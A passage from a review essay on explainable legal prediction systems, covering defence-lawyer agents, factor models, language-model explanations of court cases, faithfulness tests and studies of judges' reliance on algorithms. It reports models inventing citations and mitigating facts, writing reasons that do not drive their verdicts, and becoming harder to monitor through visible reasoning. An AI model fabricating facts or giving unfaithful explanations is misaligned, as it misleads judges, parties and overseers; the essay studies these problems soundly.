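| | With defence lawyer | 16.7% | 31.3% |

The elements and the three steps did not protect innocent people by themselves. In a separate test, a system with a neutral critic in place of the lawyer still convicted 56% of innocent people. The protection seems to have come from the lawyer's instructions to argue for one side.

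Much of the gain comes from making the system more likely to acquit any defendant. Jeong and Lee acknowledge this, describing the lawyer as a counterweight rather than an improvement to the reasoning. Criminal law prefers wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, but a system that acquits a third of the guilty is accepting many arguments that real courts rejected. The effect also depends on the model. With GPT-4.1-mini, the share of real Korean acquittals that the system got wrong fell only from 59.7% to 58.5%.

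This is still the closest any of these systems comes to answering the other side, as a legal justification does. The defence argument may be more useful to a reviewer than the verdict. A reviewer checking a prediction of robbery would learn that the accused might have slipped, and could then look for the camera recording.

### Factors and precedents

Identifying the elements of a legal rule does not complete the analysis. The law may require force to be deliberate without listing what makes a push deliberate, so courts weigh the circumstances and compare earlier cases. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law were modelling this reasoning long before neural classifiers became popular. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trace this work to two programs, HYPO (1991) and CATO (1997), which represent cases as sets of factors. A factor is a circumstance that favours one side without settling the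 case, and its strength can depend on the context.

Suppose the accused in an earlier case claimed to have tripped, but the court found his push deliberate because he had just taken a bag and the victim was holding on to him. The prosecution in the phone case could cite that decision because both factors are present again. The two-handed push makes the prosecution's case even stronger, so a court that reached the opposite result would have to explain why. The defence could distinguish the precedent by replying that this pavement was icy and the earlier one was dry. A classifier trained on the earlier case might also be more likely to predict robbery because of it, but the case's influence would be spread across millions of numerical weights, so nobody could distinguish it.

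Another line of research turns statutes into programs. *From Formal Models to Practical Tools* (Atkinson, Collenette and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach that began with a formal version of the British Nationality Act. The program prompts the user for the facts of a case, applies the rules and explains the result. Its explanation is faithful because it shows the rules the program applied.

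Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases*, used methods from research on argument to build a formal model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They turned the model into decision-support tools and evaluated how effective and usable the tools were. Such a model works from specific findings to broader conclusions. To decide whether a trial took too long, for example, it could combine findings on how complex the case was and how the authorities and the applicant behaved. That answer then feeds into whether the state violated Article 6. At each level, a user can see which findings led to the conclusion and dispute any of them.

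Someone has to supply the findings. A person can read the file and answer the program's questions, but that is too slow for thousands of cases. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, therefore trained language networks to find the factors in the text of ECtHR cases and let the legal model reason from them. They tested the networks at three levels of the model, from more concrete to more abstract. If a network decides directly whether a trial took too long, the legal model has little left to explain. Finding detailed factors can give a reviewer a fuller explanation, but it creates more chances for a mistake.

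### What the structure costs

Hu and colleagues produced ten rough attributes in ten hours of annotation. Fuller descriptions take much longer to write; Chinese legal experts spent seven months on the elements of 155 common charges. Language models can draft such descriptions quickly, but when a sample was checked, their drafts scored 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.60 for the experts' versions. Training a network to find factors also requires annotated cases. Lyu and colleagues hired eight people who had passed China's legal qualification exam to annotate their 23,717 cases.

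The law also changes, and someone then has to update the model. An amended definition of robbery might mean rewriting one rule. A new line of precedent is harder to incorporate because it may gradually change how much weight a factor carries. Ordinary classifiers have this problem too, since one trained on old judgments keeps predicting results under the old law, with no sign that it is out of date. A written rule at least shows which version of the law the system is applying.

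Errors in reading the text are probably the greatest drawback. If a network judges each of the five elements of robbery correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right in only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. Even flawless rules cannot correct these mistakes, and the explanation looks just as orderly when a finding is wrong. Language models have made the reading step much easier to build, and Jeong and Lee's system extracts the people, the act and the state of mind without any annotated examples. But a reviewer still has to check each finding against the evidence.

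### Can a prediction be a reason for a judge?

Suppose the judge in the phone case has only the six facts and leans towards theft, and the software then assigns robbery a probability of 0.85. Should the judge give that prediction any weight?

One view is that a predicted probability describes other cases. Even if courts convicted of robbery in 85 of 100 cases with similar facts sections, some of those courts had a recording and others had a confession, and this judge has neither. The probability is also of little help to a judge who disagrees with it. The judge may have missed something, the case may be unusual, or the earlier courts may have been wrong, and the judge cannot work out which from the probability. This argument fits Bex and Prakken's conclusion that only the explanation could be useful in an individual case.

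When a court follows a precedent, the losing side can argue that its facts and reasons do not apply to the present case. An average of past outcomes gives the accused no such facts or reasons to challenge. Relying on a predictor also risks circularity, because if judges defer to it, their judgments become training data and strengthen the pattern they followed.

The case for prediction is stronger where the law leaves the court a choice and consistency matters in itself. Someone sentenced to four years when others got two for the same conduct has a real complaint, and a prediction of the usual sentence is relevant to it. What courts usually do can therefore be a reason for a particular sentence, even though it is no reason to find that a push was deliberate. JusticeAgent treats past practice in roughly this way. Its judge agent takes the facts from the element graph but also receives information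 about what courts have done in comparable circumstances. Without that information, it predicted the exact sentence in 64.8% of cases instead of 70.3%.

Predictions might also help courts organise their work. In *Tackling the Backlog*, Atkinson, Bareham and colleagues argue that technology for reducing backlogs has to target specific bottlenecks, and they built a tool to cut the number of incorrectly completed forms. A predictor that picked out straightforward cases for a faster procedure would help in a similar way. Its selections would need less justification than a judgment does, provided that a person could move a case back to the ordinary procedure.

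A third use is to flag unusual decisions for review. Suppose that 50 of a court's 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that the software predicts a different outcome in 40 of those and in 190 of the sound ones. It flags 230 decisions, of which 17% are wrong, compared with 5% of all decisions. That higher error rate is a good reason to reread the flagged cases, but it does not justify reversing them, since about five out of six are sound. The other ten wrong decisions would not be flagged, so a court would also need to check some unflagged ones.

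The legal realists, a group of mostly American lawyers active in the 1920s and 1930s, argued that judges often reach a result first and find the legal reasons afterwards. If so, a judge's reasons may be plausible without being faithful, which is the same fault that critics find in software. Kort's decision to set aside the Supreme Court's stated reasoning looks sensible on this view.

The usual reply is that published reasons can be tested regardless of how the judge arrived at them. An appeal court can check, without knowing the judge's thoughts, whether the judge stated the rule correctly, whether evidence supports each finding, and whether the judgment answers the accused's account. If the recording shows the accused slipping, the court overturns the robbery conviction, even if the judge sincerely believed it was right.

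The argument that reasons only have to survive testing is a good defence of giving them, but it seems to justify software's reasons as well. A system could predict robbery from the words "central station", attach a sound legal argument, and pass. That might do no harm in a single case with strong evidence, but it would over many cases, because the argument would not limit the next prediction. QAjudge is safer in this respect because its charge has to follow from its answers. If the argument is written separately, appeals could catch individual convictions that the evidence did not support, but they would not reveal that people arrested near the station kept facing the more serious charge.

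## Do explanations written by language models supply the missing reasoning?

A language model can write out the full argument that a highlight only suggests. It is trained on a vast amount of writing, including published judgments, and generates text piece by piece, with each piece based on what came before. Given the facts of a case and an instruction such as "predict whether the appeal succeeds and explain why", it returns an outcome and several paragraphs of reasons. The instruction may include a few worked examples. Researchers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on cases paired with the kind of explanations they want it to produce.

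The reasons look like a judgment because the model is imitating judgments. In the phone case, it would probably define robbery, go through the elements and reject the accused's claim that he slipped. It could do this just as fluently if there were no camera recording.

A language model's written reasons can contribute to its prediction only if it writes them before stating the outcome. The model can then draw on them, but it might have reached the same outcome without them.

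### Explanations of Indian appeals

Much of the research on written explanations uses Indian appeals. Experts explained 56 judgments for ILDC, which was enough to test a model but not to train one, so *Legal Judgment Reimagined* collected explanations for all 15,222 judgments in PredEx. Ten law students copied out the passages they considered pivotal to the judge's reasoning and were instructed not to add their own analysis. A model fine-tuned on these passages learns how judges justify outcomes, but it isn't trained to report how it reached its own prediction.

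Half of the appeals in the test set succeeded, so guessing would be right about half the time. These are the results when the models had to predict and explain together:

| Model | Correct predictions | Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-1) | Expert rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 51% | 0.31 | 2.24 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 50% | 0.32 | 3.06 |
| Llama 2 (7B), fine-tuned | 52% | 0.50 | 2.84 |

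The original Llama model predicted outcomes poorly. Its macro-F1 was 0.38, close to the 0.33 it would get by giving the same answer every time, while an older kind of classifier that gave no explanation got 78% right. Yet experts who read 50 of the Llama model's explanations rated 37 of them at least a 3, meaning partially accurate but missing critical details. If the model was right about half the time on those 50 cases, as it was overall, at least a dozen of the 37 explanations supported the wrong outcome.

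*TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) set a harder task, in which the model is given only the facts. The model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, predicts the outcome and then explains it. Its predictions were right in about 54% of cases, compared with 61% for an ordinary classifier. The paper acknowledges that the problem of invented content in the explanations remains unsolved.

*Vichara* takes a more structured approach. It breaks a case into "decision points", each recording an issue, who decided it, the outcome and, where available, the reasoning and the date. If the accused in the phone case appealed, one decision point might be that the trial court found the push deliberate because of the recording. The system works in six stages:

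1. Label each sentence of the document as a fact, an argument, a precedent, a ruling and so on.
2. Use the facts to identify the parties, the dispute and what the appellant wants.
3. Extract the decision points.
4. Keep those decided by the court now hearing the appeal, add the last sentence labelled as that court's ruling, and summarise what it ruled.
5. Compare the ruling with what the appellant wanted, and predict that the appeal succeeds if the appellant gets any of it.
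6. Write an explanation under fixed headings: facts, issues, law, reasoning and conclusion.

With GPT-4o mini as the language model, Vichara had an F1 score of 81.5 on PredEx and 80.3 on the ILDC cases. But as with other systems tested on ILDC, the input still contains the court's findings on individual issues. Stage 4 of Vichara looks for these findings, which reveal much of the outcome. The system is therefore closer to a tool for summarising judgments than to one for predicting them, and its explanations largely report the court's reasoning.

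The structure does affect the predictions, since accuracy on the ILDC cases fell from 80% to 72% without decision points. Someone could also trace a wrong prediction back to a misread decision point, which is impossible with a single block of text. The final explanation is less informative about the prediction, because the model receives the predicted outcome in its instructions and writes reasons to fit it.

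### What the scores measure

Three advocates rated Vichara's explanations, reading 25 from each of four language models. Two of their criteria, clarity and linking, came from Nigam and colleagues. Clarity is how well the explanation is written, and linking is how well it connects the facts and the law to the predicted outcome. Vichara added a criterion for how useful the explanation is to a legal professional.

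| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | Word overlap on PredEx (ROUGE-1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 38.6 |
| Mistral (7B) | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 38.7 |

Qwen's explanations had the highest word overlap but the lowest rating for linking. ROUGE-1 counts the words that an explanation shares with a reference text, so an explanation can score well while getting a key legal point wrong. "The accused pushed the owner deliberately" and "the accused pushed the owner accidentally" share five of their six words and would score 0.83, although only the first supports a finding of robbery. More elaborate measures compare meanings instead of words, but they still score an explanation by how closely it resembles the reference.

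The advocates' ratings are better evidence of quality, but they measure plausibility. For linking, an explanation gets the top mark if it "clearly supports the predicted decision", whether or not that decision is right. GPT-4o mini's 75 ratings averaged 4.96, which puts their total only three points below the maximum. If its predictions were wrong in about a fifth of the rated cases, as they were overall, the advocates must have given nearly full marks to arguments for wrong results too.

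The definition of usefulness is also ambiguous. In the main text of the paper, an explanation is useful if it helps a lawyer understand the court's reasoning, but the instructions to the advocates refer to the reasoning behind the AI's decision. An explanation could clarify the court's reasoning without showing how the AI reached its decision.

### Does the prediction depend on the stated reasons?

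Altering a decisive fact, as Chen, Cai and colleagues did to test predictions, can also help to show whether a model relies on the facts it cites. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, used the test for this purpose on Chinese criminal cases. They first fine-tuned a small model on explanations by a larger "teacher" model, which saw each case together with the real judgment. The explanations had to proceed from the facts to the law article, the charge and finally the sentence. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, with the reward

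R = αR(legal) + βR(structure) + γR(consistency)

The first term rewards correct predictions, the second rewards including all four steps at sufficient length, and the third rewards steps that fit together. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts.

Lawyers then edited one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The original model changed its answer as the law required in 43% of cases, the fine-tuned model in 61%, and the model with both kinds of training in 83%. When the teacher could argue backwards from the known answer, the last figure was only 60%. Training on after-the-fact justifications therefore seems to produce a model whose answers depend less on the facts.

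The improvement is somewhat weaker evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction than Kang and colleagues suggest, because a classifier that wrote nothing could also correctly change its prediction when the quantity of drugs increases. Part of the consistency reward could also reinforce shortcuts, because it uses a simple statistical model of which articles usually go with which facts. If most robberies in the training data happened near the central station, mentioning the station could raise the reward for citing the robbery article.

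A more direct test is to change the reasoning itself. In the phone case, a researcher could replace "deliberately pushed" with "accidentally pushed" in the model's draft and ask the model to finish it. If the model still concluded that the offence was robbery, that step had no effect on the conclusion. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) cites a study of this kind in which twelve models, tested on tasks outside law, often kept their original predictions after researchers altered an intermediate step.

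Sadhu and colleagues tested whether a model's verdict depends on the legal authority it names. They asked six openly available models whether a state had violated Article 8 of the Convention (private and family life), then asked about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) using the same facts. The models nearly always named the article they were asked about, because the instructions required it, but their verdicts changed in only 31% to 59% of cases.

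Those figures are hard to interpret because the correct answer is sometimes the same for both articles. The researchers therefore also looked at questions about confidentiality agreements where the two correct answers differed, so the verdict should have changed every time. It changed in 50% to 67% of cases, though each model was tested on only twelve. Ordinary mistakes could explain most of the shortfall. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly, with independent errors, gives two different answers when it is right both times or wrong both times, which happens in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. The study therefore does not show that the models ignored the authorities, but it does show that naming an authority is weak evidence of relying on it, since the models named them almost automatically.

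Running the same case several times is an easier check. If a model predicted robbery ten times out of ten but cited the recording in four answers and the bruised wrist in the other six, a reviewer would have good reason to doubt that either was the real basis. Vichara reports that accuracy varied very little across five runs, but the advocates rated explanations from only one of them, and stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable reasons. Even identical reasons would not prove faithfulness, because a model can repeat a stock justification.

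Research outside law has produced mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answer to an altered question, and found that it does. But explanations can also mislead badly. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race and marital status but not the occupation, the model reversed its prediction.

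Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model can decide a case without writing anything down, its decision may depend less on the reasons it does write.

### Invented citations and facts

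A reviewer can check a citation without knowing how the model works. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Since then, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a public database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves. Earlier, in July, Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) put the number of cases at over 1,700. These totals do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a mistake.

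Systems that draft decisions have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an attempt to use language models to write decisions for Poland's National Board of Appeal. A key problem was that the models tended to cite provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist. The researchers reduced this risk by limiting the justification to provisions and facts that the system had already extracted. *Falkor-IRAC* criticises the Indian systems it reviews for not checking whether their generated reasoning can be traced to real precedents.

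Invented facts can be harder to notice than invented cases. A sample output in Kang and colleagues' paper concerns a man who pushed a neighbour during an argument about drainage pipes. The model starts from about one year, then reduces the sentence to ten months because the man surrendered voluntarily and confessed. The facts printed with the example mention neither. Unless the researchers shortened them, the model made up mitigating circumstances that look ordinary in a Chinese criminal judgment. The real sentence was 12 months.

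Software can catch some of these errors by confirming that a cited case exists and contains the quotation, or by requiring a paragraph number for every fact. It is harder to confirm that the case supports the argument. Sadhu and colleagues also point out that an explanation may be accurate without the verdict depending on it, or inaccurate even though the verdict does. A model may cite a real and relevant precedent that had no effect on its verdict, or invent a citation while its verdict follows the correct law.

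### Has the model already read the judgment?

A language model's training data may include the judgment that a researcher asks it to predict. The judgments in ILDC and PredEx come from Indian Kanoon, a public website. Training data collected from the web could easily include many of them, along with news reports and later judgments that discuss them.

This kind of contamination is a particular problem when evaluating explanations. A model that has memorized a judgment can reproduce the judge's reasons as well as the result, so its explanation would score highly both with experts and in a comparison with the reference text. This hardly matters for Vichara, because its input already includes the court's findings, but it could make a system given only the facts look much better at legal reasoning than it is.

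Changing a decisive fact partly guards against memorization, because a model that relies on memory will tend to give the original result. Testing on undecided cases is safer. In June 2026, National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) described giving three commercial legal platforms the materials in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police use of location data, before the Supreme Court had ruled, so none of them could have read the judgment. But one case, with one attempt per platform, is very little evidence of how often they are right.

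*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) reports a larger test comparing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued before the Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly accurately, but the usual measures overstated how well they did.

Language models seem particularly weak at predicting how the justices divide. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes how Sarah Isgur, the editor of SCOTUSblog, gave a popular model the briefs from the 2024–25 term. The model predicted that 21% of decisions would be unanimous and 42% would split 6–3, but 42% were unanimous and 15% split 6–3. Isgur thinks the models reflect media coverage that describes the Court in political terms.

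A model can pick the right winner for the wrong reason. If it predicts a 6–3 ruling along ideological lines and the Court rules unanimously for the same side on a procedural point, the prediction still counts as correct in an accuracy score. A lawyer who relied on the model's explanation would have prepared the wrong argument. Human forecasters also set a high standard. According to the Civitas Institute, players of FantasySCOTUS, an online prediction game, collectively got 94.74% of the 2025–26 cases right.

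### Do models follow the law better than judges?

The best-known evidence that a model can decide according to legal rules comes from *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment used an invented appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

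Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way, while the judges had responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

In an April 2026 lecture covered by UChicago News, Posner described another experiment, in which human judges and language models decided which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

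The war crimes experiment is in some ways better evidence of legal reasoning than a high rating from an advocate, because the researchers varied the precedent and the sympathy separately and could see which one affected the decision. But the experiment does not show that the model's written reasons were faithful. Posner raised this problem in the lecture, saying of the models' arguments that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

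Other experiments suggest that models are not always consistent. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases and changed the order of the evidence for and against the accused. The order affected both models' judgments of guilt, though GPT-5.2's less strongly, and better instructions did not reliably fix this. The Chinese sentencing experiments by Hu, Xue and colleagues also found that irrelevant details, such as a defendant's sex, could change a model's answer. A model may ignore sympathy when a precedent settles the question but respond to irrelevant features when it has to weigh evidence or choose a sentence.

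Models acting as judges can also be persuaded. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote arguments for each side and another decided how a US, English or Irish court should rule. Scottish Legal News reports in *Study* that the quality of the arguments influenced every major model tested. Some of this influence is desirable, since a judge should respond to a good argument, but it becomes a problem when a party wins because its argument was better written rather than because its case was stronger.

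Even perfect consistency might not make a good judge. Posner called the AI a "formalist", meaning it applies the rules strictly and disregards wider considerations such as fairness. An unpleasant defendant with a good legal point would probably prefer such a judge. But Posner noted that law students are formalists too, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. In his view, human judging also depends on experience and social context, and models learn only the "official story" in courts' published opinions. A rule may also lead to a result nobody intended, and a judge who notices the unfairness may be the first to find a legal reason for an exception.

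If real judges respond to sympathy, a formalist model that follows precedent will sometimes make a better legal argument but a less accurate forecast. In those cases, one written explanation cannot serve both a lawyer who needs the forecast and a judge who needs the legal argument.

### Can a reader simply check the argument?

A reader can test a model's argument on its merits, regardless of what produced it, just as an appeal court tests a judge's reasons. If a model writes that the recording shows the accused standing still when he pushed the owner, the judge can watch the recording to check.

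Written explanations have an advantage over highlights because a judge can verify their statements, while highlights contain no statements to check. But checking each statement does not reveal what the explanation omits. Every sentence could be accurate even if the explanation never mentioned the accused's denial. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to read the case file, which the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

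In court, an opponent can answer a barrister's argument, but a predictor's explanation usually comes without a counterargument, even though the same model could have written one. If the model predicts robbery, a reviewer could ask it for the best case for theft and check both arguments. If only one holds up, the comparison has shown which charge is better supported. If both do, the arguments have not settled the case, and the reviewer still does not know why the model predicted robbery.

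Checking a model's argument helps least where the law allows a range of results. Suppose a model recommends 12 months for one defendant and 10 for another who did the same thing, because the first has a rural household registration. It could justify the 12 months by citing the seriousness of the injury and the 10 by citing the defendant's remorse. Both explanations could be true, properly cited and legally sound without mentioning the registration. A reviewer would have to change the registration and run the case again to detect its effect.

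## Do explanations help judges and parties check a prediction, or only raise their trust?

An explanation can help someone make better decisions, work faster or trust a system more. Only better decisions show that it is useful for review. A judge might finish sooner because the rationale points to the decisive facts, or because it looks so thorough that checking seems unnecessary. Greater trust is an improvement only if the prediction deserves it. In the phone case, an accused person who trusts a wrong prediction of robbery is worse off than one who doubts it, because he is less likely to challenge it.

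### How to test whether a rationale exposes errors

A suitable experiment would show participants a mixture of correct and incorrect predictions. A randomly chosen half would also see the system's rationales, including those for its incorrect predictions. The researchers would then count how often participants in each group accepted correct predictions and rejected incorrect ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses a common term, "appropriate reliance", for doing both.

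A single accuracy score would hide the difference between the two. Suppose that 80 of 100 predictions are correct and the experiment produces these invented results:

| | Correct predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Prediction and rationale | 76 | 6 | 82 |

People shown rationales make eight more right decisions but catch four fewer of the system's errors. They are more willing to agree with the system whether or not it is right. Someone who accepted every prediction without reading the case would make 80 right decisions.

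The system should therefore be about as accurate as the people in the experiment, so that always following it has no obvious advantage. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did this by setting their simulated AI's accuracy to 80%, after people in pilot studies had scored 83.5%.

It can be hard to show that a legal prediction is wrong, because a result that differs from the court's may still be defensible. Researchers could address this by writing pairs of cases that clearly require different results, such as the phone case with and without the camera recording. The experiment should also include correct predictions made on bad grounds, such as robbery predicted from the words "central station". Participants would be right to accept the charge in such a case, so the researchers would have to ask them separately whether the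 rationale supports it.

The design of an experiment can change how people respond. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges whose response to a score depends partly on design choices, such as which cases come with a score. A participant who sees one wrong prediction in every five will probably stay more alert than a judge who sees one a month, so a laboratory result could overstate how many errors a court would catch.

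### Highlights and legal work

The study closest to this design, *Scalable and Explainable Legal Prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021), used attention weights from a model that predicts legal decisions to highlight the important text in a case. In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions. A group that small could miss a modest benefit, but in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (2020), Branting called the approach ineffective for decision support.

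Highlights have been better at saving time in a different task, checking summaries. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, studied two experienced legal editors who review machine-written summaries of the allegations in lawsuits, comparing two kinds of highlights with none. Attention highlights shaded words according to the weight the model gave them. Source highlights used a separate formula to match the summary's wording to sentences in the lawsuit.

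| Type of highlight | Median time with highlights | Median time without |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 83 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Source | 118 seconds | 120 seconds |

The editors trusted the summaries more when they had attention highlights, but the researchers did not measure the quality of the edited summaries. The interviews suggest that the editors saved some of this time by checking less. One editor saw no highlighted injuries and felt confident that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". This inference was risky because the model processed only the first 4,800 words of each document and the software left everything after that unshaded, including any injuries.

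The editors trusted the source highlights less and sometimes spent longer checking that the highlighted passage was the right one. That extra checking may be useful for a reviewer. Attention highlights also helped the editors catch at least one error, a summary that described an insurance dispute as a car accident case.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested the same software on 206 law students, who read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. Attention highlights reduced their time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality. One-sentence summaries made no difference, and the two together saved less time than highlights alone.

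This is much better evidence that highlights save time, and a parallel study by the same group found no sign that students neglected the unhighlighted sections. But the researchers used only complaints whose machine-written summaries two lawyers had judged ready to publish, a standard met by only 58 of the initial 100. The students therefore never had to notice a serious mistake by the software, which a reviewer of predictions has to do.

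### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Experiments outside law have tested this more directly, with mostly discouraging results. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without a written explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also found that explanations improved people's overall use of the advice, but it warns against concluding that they helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

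*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an online experiment in which explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. People followed the AI more often than they should have, but this made their decisions only slightly worse. The result suggests that simply telling people to be more sceptical would not help much. They also need a way to tell which advice to reject.

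Some explanations do help people check a prediction. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze, and the explanation showed a path from the start to the exit the AI had chosen. People could check the AI's answer by following the path, and explanations could reduce over-reliance. In Qu, Arguello and Wang's *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (2021), highlighted sentences helped people using a search tool to reject labels a classifier had wrongly assigned.

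In both tasks, people could compare the explanation with something in front of them, which legal highlights seldom allow. In the phone case, a list of elements like JusticeAgent's would be easier to check. It would mark deliberate force as "unestablished", so the judge would know to look for a recording or a witness.

Branting proposes something similar for people without lawyers. The system would find legally meaningful facts in the text and predict the outcome from them, so it could show claimants which missing fact weakens their case. This seems more promising than highlighting, but Branting notes a serious lack of research on what such people need and leaves testing the explanations with them to future work.

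### Do judges rely too much on algorithms?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Many experiments may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing work like their own found much weaker evidence of bias or none. A judge who has to sign the judgment has more reason to check a prediction than someone paid by the task.

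Field research has also found little sign that judges defer blindly. Most of it concerns scores that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, though they would have made some of the same decisions without it. The rates of wrongly releasing or detaining people did not change significantly. Nielsen and colleagues describe a later trial in Iowa in which the same tool made some decisions more lenient and others harsher, so judges do not always ignore it.

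However, judges can reject advice without catching its errors. In Virginia, judges often departed from a sentencing tool's recommendations, and did so more harshly for Black defendants. A study of 62 judges, also reviewed in *Man and machine*, found that some made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. Based on a count of overrides alone, both groups would appear to be exercising independent judgment.

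These studies tested scores and recommendations, so they provide little evidence about explanations. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) examined how eight sitting judges from two US states responded to explanations. All the judges worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that recommends conditions for releasing defendants before trial. The judges talked through their decisions on invented defendants. After each decision, the researchers showed them counterfactual explanations, each giving a single change to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation.

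No explanation changed a judge's decision once the judge understood it. At first, the judges thought the hypothetical changes to the defendant's record were real. Some were confused because one change made the recommendation stricter and another made it more lenient. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them because they had to decide about the actual defendant. Better training for the second group of four did not solve the problem.

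The initial misunderstanding is dangerous because a judge could detain someone over a conviction that appeared only in an explanation. The judges' later indifference is a problem for the CJEU's view, in the credit-scoring case, that a counterfactual may be a sufficient explanation. A judge might be told that the predicted probability of robbery would fall if the phone incident had happened elsewhere. The judge could reply that it happened at the station, and miss the evidence that the classifier relies on an irrelevant fact.

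Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training may be responsible. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they are less used to asking how a program would respond to a different defendant. One judge, however, said that a large change in the recommendation after a small change in the record would raise doubts about the tool.

Eight judges are too few to establish how judges in general would react. The judges had also committed to a decision before seeing each explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The researchers did not score the judges on whether they caught wrong recommendations.

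A warning about the system may be easier to use than an explanation of one prediction. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. People showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone, but only marginally less than with recommendations and no chart. The bias figures were random numbers that described no real model, so any benefit probably came from reminding people to watch for bias. This gives some support to warnings like those required in *Loomis*, but it is not evidence that people can use an explanation to find a particular error.

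### Trust and the decision to appeal

The people affected by a ruling can also check it, mainly by appealing. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that ordinary people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. Giving the parties a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap.

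Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with help from AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

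| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable (cognitive trust) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process (affective trust) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The researchers think explanations increase trust by making the process feel fair. Feeling respected mattered most, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Respect matters in its own right, and someone who understands a correct ruling may reasonably decide not to spend money fighting it.

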